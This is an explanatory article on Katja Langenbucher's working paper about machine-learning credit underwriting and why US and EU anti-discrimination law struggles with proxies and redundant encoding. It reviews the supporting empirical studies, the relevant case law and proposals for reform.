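# Katja Langenbucher's "Consumer Credit in the Age of AI – Beyond Anti-Discrimination Law"

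## The paper and the lending practice it examines

Consumer credit is money lent to private individuals through mortgages, credit cards, instalment loans, and buy-now-pay-later purchases. Deciding whether to grant such a loan, and at what price, is called underwriting. Lenders have long based this decision on statistics, and some now use machine learning models, which learn from data which of many variables correlate with repayment. In *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, Katja Langenbucher (2023) asks what US and EU law can do when such models treat some groups of applicants worse than others.

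Anti-discrimination law in both places looks for an identifiable attribute or practice that led to a decision. Langenbucher argues that when a model works with bundles of correlated variables, even the lender who runs it often can't identify one. She therefore argues that legislators should turn to the design of financial regulation, including control over the quality of models and data, and rights for borrowers to correct their data and learn why a lender refused them. She describes these proposals as rough and preliminary, and they are closer to a list of problems for legislators than a draft statute.

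Langenbucher is a professor of law at Goethe University Frankfurt. She is also affiliated with SciencesPo in Paris and holds a regular visiting post at Fordham Law School in New York. In her *Disclosure Form* (2026), she lists for 2023 to 2025 a seat on the administrative council of the German financial regulator BaFin and a paid speech for the scoring company SCHUFA.

*Consumer Credit in the Age of AI* appeared in three working paper series. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) issued it in November 2022 as Law Working Paper 663/2022, and the Frankfurt research institute SAFE issued it in December as Working Paper 369. It is also No. 42 in the series of LawFin, Goethe University's centre for law and finance. Langenbucher revised the text early in 2023. The ECGI cover is dated February, but her blog summary dates the revision to January. In the abstract of the 2022 SAFE version,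 she promised a first step towards principles of fair lending, whereas in the revised abstract she proposes to reorient the debate towards financial regulation.

Her publication lists show no journal version. *All Publications*, kept by Goethe University's Institute for Monetary and Financial Stability (IMFS) with entries up to October 2026, has the paper under working papers and blog posts. SAFE's *Publications Katja Langenbucher*, which includes entries from 2026, does not have it under journal articles. She did publish a German article in 2023 on the EU's plans against discriminatory lending, and built on the argument in a 2025 book chapter, *The Surprising Impotence of Anti-Discrimination Law in the Age of AI*.

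### How lenders predict default

A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it has to infer this from what it can observe. Until the 1960s, credit managers put great weight on "character", which they judged largely by impression. From the 1930s onwards, statistics offered an alternative, in which a lender compares the applicant with past borrowers who were similar on a short list of variables and checks how often those borrowers defaulted. Traditional US credit scores (numerical estimates of how likely a person is to repay) still work roughly this way, using a regression on past credit history and current credit use.

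Thorough checks would have found more good borrowers than the short list did, but they were slow and expensive, and most lenders preferred speed and volume. That choice disadvantaged people whom the list describes badly. Langenbucher reports a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimate that 26 million Americans had no file with the major credit bureaus and another 19 million had files too thin or too old to yield a score. Her example is a professor with a spotless record at her bank in Germany who moves to New York and has no American utility bill or payment history.

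Some of these people would repay reliably, though their ordinary credit scores do not show it. The literature calls them "invisible primes". Whether a lender looks for them depends on the cost of the search. Suppose a closer check costs $40, one low-scoring applicant in twenty turns out to be a good risk, and a loan to that person earns $500. Finding each good risk then costs $800, so the lender does better to reject all twenty. If software cuts the cost of a check to $1, finding each one costs $20, and searching the same pool of applicants becomes profitable.

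Low-cost credit checks need data, much of which now comes from outside the usual credit file. These alternative data include education, online payments, phone brand, and the number of typing errors in a message. Variables that help in one market may not help in another. The US online lender Upstart found that better-educated applicants gained most from its model. Langenbucher cites a 2021 study of an Indian lender in which Agarwal and colleagues instead expected larger gains for borrowers with little education. That study used phone data, some of which has no obvious link to money. For example, borrowers with a dating app on their phone had a 17% higher default risk.

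### Discrimination in economics and in law

Economists distinguish two reasons why a lender might treat groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, the lender acts on a dislike of a group, even if this means turning away profitable customers. In statistical discrimination, the lender uses group membership as a signal of risk. Standard theory predicts that competition will eliminate taste-based discrimination because it costs the lender money. Statistical discrimination can be profitable, so lenders have no reason to stop it in a competitive market.

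Anti-discrimination law does not distinguish between lenders who act on prejudice and those who act on group statistics. If women as a group defaulted more often, a lender who charged them more for that reason would be acting on sex just as surely as one who disliked women. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate in any kind of credit on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. The Fair Housing Act (FHA), part of the Civil Rights Act of 1968, covers home loans, and its grounds include race, sex, disability and familial status. These grounds are called protected characteristics.

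US and EU law both recognise two forms of unlawful discrimination. Basing a lending decision on a protected characteristic is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in the EU. Using a neutral factor or practice that disadvantages a protected group, without sufficient justification, is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU. In 2015 the US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but when Langenbucher wrote, it had not done so for consumer credit in general. In the EU, existing rules rarely covered loan contracts, and the new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act were still drafts.

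The second form exists because a neutral variable can be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected trait. Part-time work is the classic European example, since it correlates with sex. In larger data sets, a first name, a taste in music or a preferred shop may correlate with race, sex or religion. When there is only one proxy, removing it from the model seems a simple remedy.

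That remedy fails when there are many proxies, because the same information is present in many variables at once. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. A data set might have 101 variables, each of which alone would predict an applicant's sex correctly 60% of the time. None of them looks like a serious proxy. But if their errors are independent, a model that takes a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, and still about 97% of the time after ten variables are deleted. Real variables overlap, so a real model would need more of them to be as accurate, but it may have thousands. This can happen without anyone intending it. A model built only to predict default will use whatever combination of variables helps, so if sex or race helps, the model can draw on that trait without having it as an input.

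Redundant encoding can also make it harder for applicants to improve their scores. Someone whose score is lower because they have no American repayment history can learn the reason and begin to build one. But if dozens of other variables lead a model to the same result, building that history may not raise the score.

### What the model learns from past loans

A lending model learns from one-sided data about earlier borrowers. When a loan goes bad, the default enters the data and the model can adjust, but when the lender rejects someone who would have repaid, the data doesn't record the mistake. Langenbucher contrasts this with a program that screens for skin cancer, which can learn from a missed melanoma if the patient comes back a year or two later. She concludes that market pressure will eventually correct models that lend too freely but will do much less about models that refuse too often.

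Lenders can learn a little about whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A rejected applicant may borrow elsewhere, and the repayment may be reported to a credit bureau, but that record describes a different loan on different terms. A lender could also make some loans despite its model's predictions to see what happens, but this means knowingly accepting losses. The lack of information is worst for people whom lenders have seldom accepted, because they appear least often in the training data.

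The loans that do appear in the data can also mislead. A borrower who can spare $250 a month and needs $5,000 for two years can repay at 8% interest, when the monthly payment is about $226, but will default at 36%, when it is about $295. A model that records only whether borrowers defaulted will then treat her as a bad risk, although the high interest rate caused the default. Langenbucher asks what follows if lenders have sold overpriced loans mainly to one racial group. Members of that group will default more often, the model will associate the variables they share with risk, and it will rate later applicants with those variables as riskier, even if they never took such a loan.

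Hiding race from the model does not fix this, because the model then cannot account for a default having meant something different in that group. Data on the price of each past loan would help more, if the lender has them. Her example is hypothetical, and she does not estimate how much of any present gap between groups arises this way.

### Three studies and what they support

Solid evidence supports the hope of finding invisible primes. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) examined 270,399 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop delivered first and sent an invoice payable within 14 days, so each purchase amounted to a short loan. Customers who had not paid after three reminders counted as having defaulted. The researchers compared a private credit bureau's score with ten variables that any website can collect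 when a visitor registers or buys, such as device type, operating system and e-mail provider.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a customer who pays as safer than one who defaults. Guessing gives 50% and perfect prediction gives 100%.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score alone | 68.3% |
| Ten digital footprint variables alone | 69.6% |
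| Both together | 73.6% |

The ten variables thus predicted default slightly better than a score built on years of financial history, and combining the two improved the prediction, so each contained information the other lacked. The difference in default rates between Apple and Android users alone was as large as that between customers with a median bureau score and customers at the 80th percentile. Customers whose e-mail address contained their own name were 30% less likely to default. The footprint worked equally well for the 6% of purchases made by customers without a bureau score, on whom the case for inclusion rests.

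The shop charged everyone the same price, so high interest cannot explain the defaults, though it might in Langenbucher's example of the overpriced loan. But the shop allowed payment by invoice only when it predicted a default risk of 10% or less, so the data contain no one it refused. About the same share of customers got credit after the shop began using the footprint, but customers with a low bureau score and a good footprint gained access, while those with a middling score and a poor footprint lost it. Berg and colleagues checked that the footprint was more than a stand-in for age or gender, but left open how far it might serve as a proxy for characteristics that lenders may not use.

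*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who gains and who loses access to credit when lenders use machine learning. It uses US mortgage data to predict each borrower's default risk with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, then compares the two predictions. A borrower "wins" if the newer model assigns a lower risk. Many borrowers in the white majority won, while Black borrowers were split about equally between winners and losers. Under machine learning, acceptance rates rose slightly and the gap in acceptance between groups narrowed slightly, but differences in interest rates between groups grew.

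Fuster and colleagues name two ways a better model can produce such a result. It may be more flexible and capture, for example, that the same level of debt means one thing at a low income and another at a high one. Or it may triangulate, using the characteristics the lender included to reconstruct one it left out, which is a form of redundant encoding. A rule against proxies addresses only triangulation. Fuster and colleagues calculate their interest rates by assuming that lenders compete and price by risk alone, so the results show what better prediction would do in such a market but do not establish what actual lenders charge.

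Measuring discrimination in lending requires data on real loans and a way to hold risk constant. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found such a way in the US mortgage system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee lenders against default for a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers match on both, they pose the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must have another cause. This inference depends on how fully the guarantee protects the lender, but it avoids the usual objection that the lender knew something about risk that the researcher did not.

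Langenbucher reports that Latinx and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing, for a total of $765 million a year. On a $200,000 loan, the 7.9-point difference is $158 a year. She adds that the algorithms of fintech lenders, firms that lend mainly through online platforms, discriminated 40% less, with differences of 5.3 and 2.0 basis points.

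These totals appear to come from an earlier draft that the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. In the published article, Bartlett and colleagues put the cost at over $450 million a year, and the advantage of fintech lenders largely disappears. On mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies, the gaps at fintech lenders were similar to those at other lenders. They were smaller only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration that were issued from 2009 to 2015, and on refinancing loans it insured in 2018 and 2019.

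The correction does not overturn the main finding that minority borrowers paid more at equal credit risk, but it weakens the evidence that automation by itself narrows the gap. The corrected figures therefore support Langenbucher's case better than the ones she used. The reason the gap persists is uncertain. She cites a conjecture by Bartlett and colleagues that minority borrowers may compare fewer offers or borrow under more time pressure, and that lenders charge them more because they can. Such pricing would reflect neither dislike of a group nor a judgement about its risk, and it would continue even if lenders predicted default perfectly.

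The German study covers purchases from 2015 and 2016, and the latest loans mentioned in the American study's published abstract are from 2019, so neither can show what current models do. More recent papers discuss possible remedies. *One threshold doesn't fit all* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) considers tailoring machine-learning predictions of default to lower-income areas instead of using a single cut-off for everyone. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* (Kabir and Ruan, 2026) examines anonymous loan applications. Anonymity can keep a loan officer from knowing an applicant's race, but a model with enough other variables may be able to infer it without the name.

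## Why Langenbucher thinks anti-discrimination law falls short

A model that can infer an applicant's race from other variables is a problem for courts, because they judge a decision mainly by what went into it. Langenbucher calls these inputs building blocks and pictures them as a chain leading to the decision. A building block can be an attribute of the applicant, such as sex, or a practice of the decision-maker, such as a hiring test. A judge identifies the suspect block, removes it and asks whether the decision would have been different. For example, a judge might ask whether an employer would have hired a woman without knowing her sex, or whether the same people would have got the job without the test.

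Lawyers call this but-for causation, because the test is whether the outcome would have occurred but for the suspect factor. In the 2022 version, Langenbucher blamed the law's "focus on causation". In the 2023 revision, she puts building blocks first and warns against reading the disparate-impact rules as an ordinary causation test. But she still removes factors and compares results throughout, so the change is mostly in vocabulary.

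Many of the US cases Langenbucher discusses arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination "because of" protected characteristics. She argues that courts can read Title VII, the FHA and the ECOA alike because the FHA uses the same phrase and the ECOA uses "on the basis of". She then applies the doctrine to three hypothetical lenders, each of which builds its own model to predict default and denies discriminating.

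### A lender who uses sex openly

One lender trains its model on protected characteristics, including sex. Its excuses are that sex is only one variable among many and that including it helps to predict default.

Considering many other variables does not protect this lender from liability. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. Partners had complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge found the complaint genuine. But the partner who explained the decision to her also advised her to "walk more femininely" and wear make-up. Four of the nine justices held, in the lead opinion, that "because of" sex does not mean "solely because of" sex. A decision based on both lawful and unlawful reasons can therefore violate the statute.

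Accurate statistics do not protect the lender either. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer and so draw more pension. Nobody disputed the average, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found discrimination, since many women die earlier than the average man and would never get back what they had overpaid. It held that even a true generalisation about a group cannot justify disadvantaging a member whom it does not fit, and that Title VII contains no defence based on cost. Langenbucher thinks a lender who called its surcharge on women a "credit-default risk adjustment" would also lose.

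European judges have reached similar results. In 2008, the Court of Justice of the European Union required no proof of a discriminatory motive in a case about an employer who would not hire "immigrants" as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the court considered a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women that let member states keep sex-based insurance premiums as an exemption with no time limit. The court held that this exemption defeated the directive's purpose and declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. Langenbucher writes that the court invalidated the directive, but it struck down only this exemption. She notes that the court has not extended the ruling to every protected characteristic. It therefore remained open whether a lender could justify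 direct discrimination on some other ground, for instance by citing the stability of credit markets.

This lender's liability is not certain, even for sex discrimination. Because of redundant encoding, the model will often return the same score without the sex variable. In those cases, an applicant who has to prove that sex changed the outcome will lose. Langenbucher acknowledges this difficulty but still concludes that the lender is liable.

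The leading opinion in Price Waterhouse illustrates the same logical problem with two forces that push an object, either of which would have moved it alone. Under the but-for test, neither force caused the movement, a conclusion the justices rejected. They required Hopkins to prove only that sex had played a part in the employer's decision. But they also let the employer escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. A lender could try to prove this by running its model without the sex variable.

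Under a later amendment to Title VII, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision for a legitimate reason can limit the employee's remedies but not defeat the claim. Congress did not make the same change to the ECOA or the FHA. An applicant could reply that a decision based on proxies for sex also lacks a legitimate reason, but the case would then depend on how the law treats proxies.

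### A lender who picks close proxies

In another of Langenbucher's examples, a lender blocks every protected characteristic but deliberately chooses variables that correlate closely with them. Normally this would not be disparate treatment or direct discrimination, because the lender doesn't use any protected characteristic. Courts make an exception when the neutral variable is a pretext. The classic US example is redlining, in which a lender refuses home loans in certain neighbourhoods to people who would otherwise qualify. US courts and regulators treat redlining based on race as disparate treatment, even if the lender never mentions race.

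Her European example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British case about admission to a swimming pool. A husband and wife were both 61. She swam free because she had reached the pensionable age for women, 60, while he had to pay because the age for men was 65. Langenbucher reads "pensionable age" as a pretext for sex and age. But the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that intention, motive and purpose were irrelevant, according to XpertHR's summary of the ruling, *Sex discrimination*. The judges asked only whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

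In the British case, pensionable age depended on sex by definition, so the ruling supports liability for an exact proxy, whatever the motive. It gives much less support when a variable identifies sex correctly only 90% of the time. Langenbucher reports that most courts and scholars seem willing to treat a perfectly correlated variable like the characteristic itself, but go no further. To hold a lender liable for a close but imperfect proxy, a borrower would have to show that the lender chose it for its effect, and lenders seldom leave evidence of that.

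The first of what Langenbucher calls hard cases is the proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can in a segregated city. Courts could manage proxies while they were few and recognisable. A model with thousands of variables may find many single proxies and far more combinations that work just as well, so she thinks proxies become the standard case rather than the exception.

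### A lender who lets the model choose

The last lender also blocks protected characteristics but lets an opaque model choose the variables, knowing that the model may find close proxies for those characteristics. Langenbucher expects this to be the most common case and finds it the most troubling. The lender wants profit and accepts the effect on women or minorities without seeking it. US case law distinguishes acting "because of" such an effect from acting "in spite of" it, so she concludes that the lender escapes liability for disparate treatment. She reaches the same result for direct discrimination in the EU.

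Courts could respond by making liability depend on the lender's motive. Langenbucher thinks this would be a step backwards, because courts have long not required proof of a bad motive when a defendant openly used sex or race. Borrowers would also struggle to prove a motive when nobody at the lender picked the variable.

Langenbucher also doesn't want lenders to be liable merely because they know of a gap between groups. Default rates can differ between groups, so a lender who tests a model's results may well find a gap. If knowing about it were enough for liability, a more precise model would be more likely to be illegal. That paradox holds when the gap reflects real differences in risk. But when the gap comes from bad data, such as defaults on overpriced loans, a better model could narrow it and reduce the lender's legal exposure.

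Her next hard case concerns traits that imply a protected characteristic. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed an employer to leave pregnancy out of its disability plan. The plan, the Court later explained in *Manhart*, separated pregnant women from non-pregnant persons, a group that included both sexes. Congress then amended Title VII to cover pregnancy. In 1990, the EU court took the opposite view to *Gilbert* and held that pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court reasoned similarly that an employer cannot penalise someone for being gay or transgender without taking that person's sex into account.

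Langenbucher asks whether a bundle of variables that predicts sex as reliably as pregnancy does would also be "inextricably linked" to sex. In her blog summary, she says the old assumption that few variables have such a link "holds no more". The paper is more cautious, and with good reason. Pregnancy implies sex because of what pregnancy is, whereas a mix of shopping habits and musical tastes that picks out women 98% of the time does so because of how people happen to behave, which may change. Langenbucher concedes that the reasoning in the pregnancy cases has little to do with correlations of this kind. Those cases would therefore give a borrower little help against an opaque model.

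### Coverage, proof and evidence in the US and the EU

A borrower facing a lender with an opaque model is left with disparate impact in the US or indirect discrimination in the EU. In early 2023, it was uncertain in both places whether borrowers could rely on either doctrine.

US law at least covered lending. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that statute refers to the consequences of actions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such wording, though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and some lower courts seemed willing to apply the doctrine to it.

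In the EU, the directives on race and sex covered only goods and services offered to the public regardless of who the customer is. A loan depends heavily on who the customer is, so loans seldom qualified, and fair lending remained largely a matter for each member state. The draft Consumer Credit Directive would have banned discrimination against consumers legally resident in the EU on many grounds, including nationality, sex, property and political opinion. It did not say whether the ban included indirect as well as direct discrimination. Langenbucher thought it should include both, since every earlier EU directive on discrimination had done so.

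The burden of proof is more favorable to borrowers in Europe than in the US. In a US disparate-treatment case without direct evidence, a plaintiff first shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified but rejected. The defendant then only has to give a lawful reason, without proving it, and the plaintiff must show that the reason is a pretext. Under the EU directives, a plaintiff presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none.

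Langenbucher also sees an advantage in EU law because plaintiffs need only show that causation is more likely than not. But the U.S. Supreme Court described much the same standard, a preponderance of the evidence, as the normal rule in Title VII cases. The two systems differ mainly in who has the burden of proof after the plaintiff makes an initial showing.

The lighter EU burden partly makes up for worse access to evidence. US plaintiffs can demand documents through discovery, while EU law gave plaintiffs no comparable right. In either system, a court might treat the list of a model's variables as a trade secret. A borrower would then struggle even to start looking for a suspect factor.

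### When no single factor explains the gap

A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a neutral factor or practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer selected manual labourers using an intelligence test that disadvantaged Black applicants and did not reasonably measure their ability to do the job. The US Supreme Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". According to Langenbucher, the plaintiffs would have lost if they had shown only that the employer had few Black workers, without identifying the test.

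The Court took the same approach in its 2015 FHA case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*. It required "robust" proof of causation so that defendants are not liable for racial disparities they did not create. EU courts also require more than statistics. A woman who complains about lower pay must point to something like a rule on part-time work, though she need not show that all part-timers are women.

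Once a borrower has named a factor and shown a gap between groups, the lender can dispute the comparison, for instance by arguing that it should include only applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. The lender can also justify the factor by showing business necessity in the US, or a legitimate aim pursued by suitable, necessary and proportionate means in the EU. Predicting default is the obvious aim. The borrower can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well.

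A claim against an opaque model may never get that far. This is the last of Langenbucher's hard cases, in which several variables together produce the gap. In an invented example, a lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men and rejects 300 of the women and 200 of the men. The model uses ten variables, including part-time work. An expert deletes that variable and retrains the model, which now rejects 250 women and 250 men. The gap has closed, so the borrower can identify part-time work as the building block that produced it.

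Now suppose the lender has the same rejection rates, but its model uses thousands of overlapping variables. The expert again deletes part-time work and retrains the model, which now rejects 297 women and 203 men. The gap shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 9.4, because many other variables supply nearly the same information, including the size and timing of deposits and the hours at which people shop. Deleting any other single variable has just as little effect.

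If the borrower keeps deleting variables and the gap closes after 500 rounds, she still can't say which variable was responsible, and the remaining model has little in common with the one that rejected her. Langenbucher raises this objection to a consumer group's test of Upstart, which compared applications that differed only in the applicant's college. She argues that the testers would have had to remove college from the model to prove that it mattered.

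Her objection assumes that the lender's model should be compared with a new one trained without the variable, but it is not obvious why. If changing one answer on the form changes the price, that answer affected the price in the model the lender used. With thousands of variables, however, a single answer may change the price very little, so most claims would still fail under this test.

The borrower could instead challenge the whole model, rather than one variable, as the neutral practice. In *Griggs*, the employer could still have hired people without the test. A lender whose underwriting is fully automated makes no decisions without the model, so there are no other rejection rates to compare with 30% and 20%. If a loan officer used the model only as advice, the borrower would have to prove that the officer alone would have produced a smaller gap. Langenbucher considers this possible but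 very hard. A court could compare the model with a substitute, such as the lender's previous scoring method, but the result would depend heavily on which substitute it chose.

The remaining option is to stop requiring borrowers to identify a building block when a lender uses an algorithm. Rejecting 30% of women and 20% of men would then be enough to make the lender justify the gap. Langenbucher rejects this option mainly because it blurs a limit on lenders' responsibility. If women in the example have lower incomes because employers discriminated against them in the past, the lender did not cause part of the gap, and *Inclusive Communities* supports her on that point. She also objects that algorithms would face a stricter rule than people. Suppose the lender's loan officers used to reject 35% of women and 20% of men. The model has cut the gap from 15 percentage points to 10, but the remaining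 gap alone would require the lender to defend the model, whereas a borrower who sued over the officers' decisions would have had to identify a practice.

Her other reasons are that courts that insist on a named factor can expose a hidden motive, and that they give a lender who learns of a harmful factor an incentive to find a better one. The second reason is weak, because a lender who must justify every large gap has at least as much incentive to look for alternatives.

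The rule Langenbucher rejects also would not make every gap unlawful. The lender could still defend its model, but would have to use data that it holds and the borrower usually cannot get. For example, a lender that could show that the gap disappears among applicants with similar incomes and debts would have a good chance of keeping its model. Langenbucher's worry about responsibility would be decisive against a rule that allowed no defence, but it has less force against this one.

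## The case for repairing anti-discrimination law

Scholars who want to repair anti-discrimination law mostly accept Langenbucher's account of the technology and agree that deleting one variable from a large model proves little. But some think courts could treat more proxies like the protected characteristics they stand for. Others would ask whether the lender could have used a fairer model, rather than which variable produced a gap.

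### Proxies as direct discrimination

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because a lender can try to justify indirect discrimination with default rates, while EU and UK law allow almost no justification for direct discrimination based on race or sex.

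They build on the British swimming pool case, in which using pensionable age counted as using sex because pensionable age depended on sex, whatever the council's motive. A model can arrive at a criterion of this kind without anyone choosing it. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool that had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges. Most women had attended neither college, but the people who lost points for this reason were women. A lending model that uses bank transactions might similarly lower the score of anyone who receives maternity pay. In such cases, a claimant would not need to show that the lender knew or intended anything.

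Langenbucher treats the swimming pool case as an exception, not as proof that European law defines direct discrimination more broadly than US law. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors find it "startling" that a lender can know about a gap between groups and still escape liability for direct discrimination. Langenbucher disagrees, because if liability depended on knowledge, a more precise model would be more illegal. This is a sound objection to that rule, but it doesn't address the maternity pay example, where liability would depend on whom the criterion affects.

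Her complaint that the proposal lacks a clear benchmark is harder to answer. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery had refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The UK Supreme Court looked for an exact correspondence between the bakery's reason and the customer's sexual orientation, and found none, since people of any orientation could support the slogan. If a lending model penalised a bundle of habits that identifies sex correctly 98% of the time, it would penalise 980 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men, and the claim would fail because of those 20 men. A court could accept 98%, but it would then need a reason to refuse 95% or 90%. Without one, the proposal would cover the use of maternity pay but miss most of what an opaque model does.

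### Searching for a fairer model

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, proposes that regulators examine the results of a lender's model instead of its inputs. They would run the model on a set of applicants and compare the prices that different groups receive. If the prices differ, the analysis would move to the last step of a disparate-impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

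Such alternatives often exist because many different models predict default about equally well while rejecting different people. Take again the invented lender whose model rejects 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. To search for an alternative, the lender retrains the model several hundred times with different variables, weights or settings. It can also have the training program count a wide gap between groups as an error, alongside wrong predictions. It then tests each version on applicants who were not in the training data, because a gap that closes in old data may reopen with new customers. The results might include these:

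| Model | Women rejected | Men rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 300 | 200 | 75.0% |
| Version A | 265 | 235 | 74.9% |
| Version B | 250 | 250 | 72.0% |

If the lender can reasonably give up 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, it has to adopt version A, which cuts the gap from 10 points to 3. It may refuse version B, which closes the gap but predicts default much less well. Nobody has to identify which variable caused the gap. Redundant encoding, which makes deleting a single variable ineffective, makes it easier to find a version with a smaller gap. When many variables contain nearly the same information about default, a model can rely less on those that also reveal an applicant's sex.

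In 2024, Gillis, Vincent Meursault and Berk Ustun published a method for simple linear models that either finds a fairer model within a permitted loss of accuracy or proves that none exists. Langenbucher cites a warning that making results equal reduces accuracy, but this kind of search limits the loss in advance.

The lender needs to know which applicants belong to which group, and in the US it often doesn't. As Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, mortgage lenders must record race and sex, but Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, generally forbids other lenders to ask. They may ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, provided that applicants can decline to answer. Few lenders do so, possibly because the results could help someone sue them. The CFPB has sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead, which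 misclassifies some people.

Regulators would also have to decide how large a gap calls for a defence. Employment lawyers use a rule of thumb that compares groups' success rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The invented lender would pass, because it approves 70% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 87.5%. Kumar and colleagues add that the Supreme Court has not said which statistic applies under the ECOA, and that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants. With limits like these, a test of results would avoid what Langenbucher fears most about liability based on output alone, which is that lenders would have to answer for every inequality they did not create.

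### Whether a whole model can be one practice

A borrower who sues must identify a practice that caused the gap before the court considers alternatives. Langenbucher considers naming the entire model as that practice but finds this hard, because nobody knows what a fully automated lender would have decided without it. Her discussion omits a provision of Title VII, the US employment statute, that bears directly on the problem.

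In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that employees must tie a disparity to a specific practice. Congress responded by amending Title VII in 1991. Employees must still show the effect of each practice they challenge, unless they demonstrate that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis". A court may then analyse the process as one practice. A memorandum in the congressional record gives the example of a prison service that set both a minimum height and a minimum weight for guards to measure strength.

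Under this exception, the failed deletion test would help the plaintiff. An expert who removes 500 variables one at a time without finding the one responsible has good evidence that the variables can't be separated. The employer could reply that software can estimate how much each variable contributed to a score, but the plaintiff could then use those estimates to name the variables.

The plaintiff would still have to show that the process caused the disparity. Courts usually assess this by comparing the people selected with the qualified applicants, so they do not need to imagine whom the same employer would have selected under a different process. *Griggs* is an older precedent for this too. The intelligence test in that case consisted of many questions, and the Court condemned its use without asking which question had produced the gap.

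It is doubtful that the exception applies to credit, because Congress put it in Title VII and added nothing similar to the ECOA or the FHA. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers sued under the age discrimination statute over a plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less seniority. Congress had not amended that statute as it had Title VII, so the Supreme Court applied the stricter rule from *Wards Cove*. The officers lost partly because they had attacked the pay plan without identifying a specific practice within it.

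A lender would say the same about a borrower who challenges its whole model. The borrower could answer that a pay plan consists of rules that a court can examine one at a time, whereas a score resembles the test in *Griggs*. This answer is reasonable, but a court would have to accept it without statutory support. Langenbucher's claim is therefore too strong for employment but defensible for credit.

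### The Upstart case

The online lender Upstart is the best available test case for these positions, because regulators, critics and an independent monitor all examined its model. In 2017, the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, stating that it did not intend to take enforcement action over the model. In return, Upstart had to report how it chose borrowers and how the model affected people with little access to credit. According to Kumar and colleagues, several Democratic senators objected that Upstart's use of educational data could harm minorities, and advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate the company's fair lending analysis.

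In 2019, the CFPB published a comparison of Upstart's model with a hypothetical one based on traditional credit scores, using data from Upstart. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average. It approved people with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often, and people under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan. The CFPB reported no concerning disparities for minorities, women or people aged 62 and over.

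In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted applications to Upstart that were identical except for the college. On a five-year, $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid about $1,700 more.

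Langenbucher objects that the testers never removed the college variable, but the study's main problem is that comparing three colleges cannot establish whether Black borrowers as a whole paid more. Disparate impact concerns groups, and the effect on a group depends on who applies and on the model's other variables, some of which may have helped Black applicants.

Langenbucher's stronger criticism is that the CFPB compared a new model with an old one, whereas discrimination law compares one group with another. Suppose a traditional model approves 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, and a new model approves 520 and 240. Total approvals rise by 27% and both groups gain, but the gap between their approval rates grows from 20 percentage points to 28. She reports that approvals, fees and interest rates at Upstart remained skewed against Black applicants, which the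 CFPB did not comment on. She adds that using traditional scores as the benchmark could hold back innovation.

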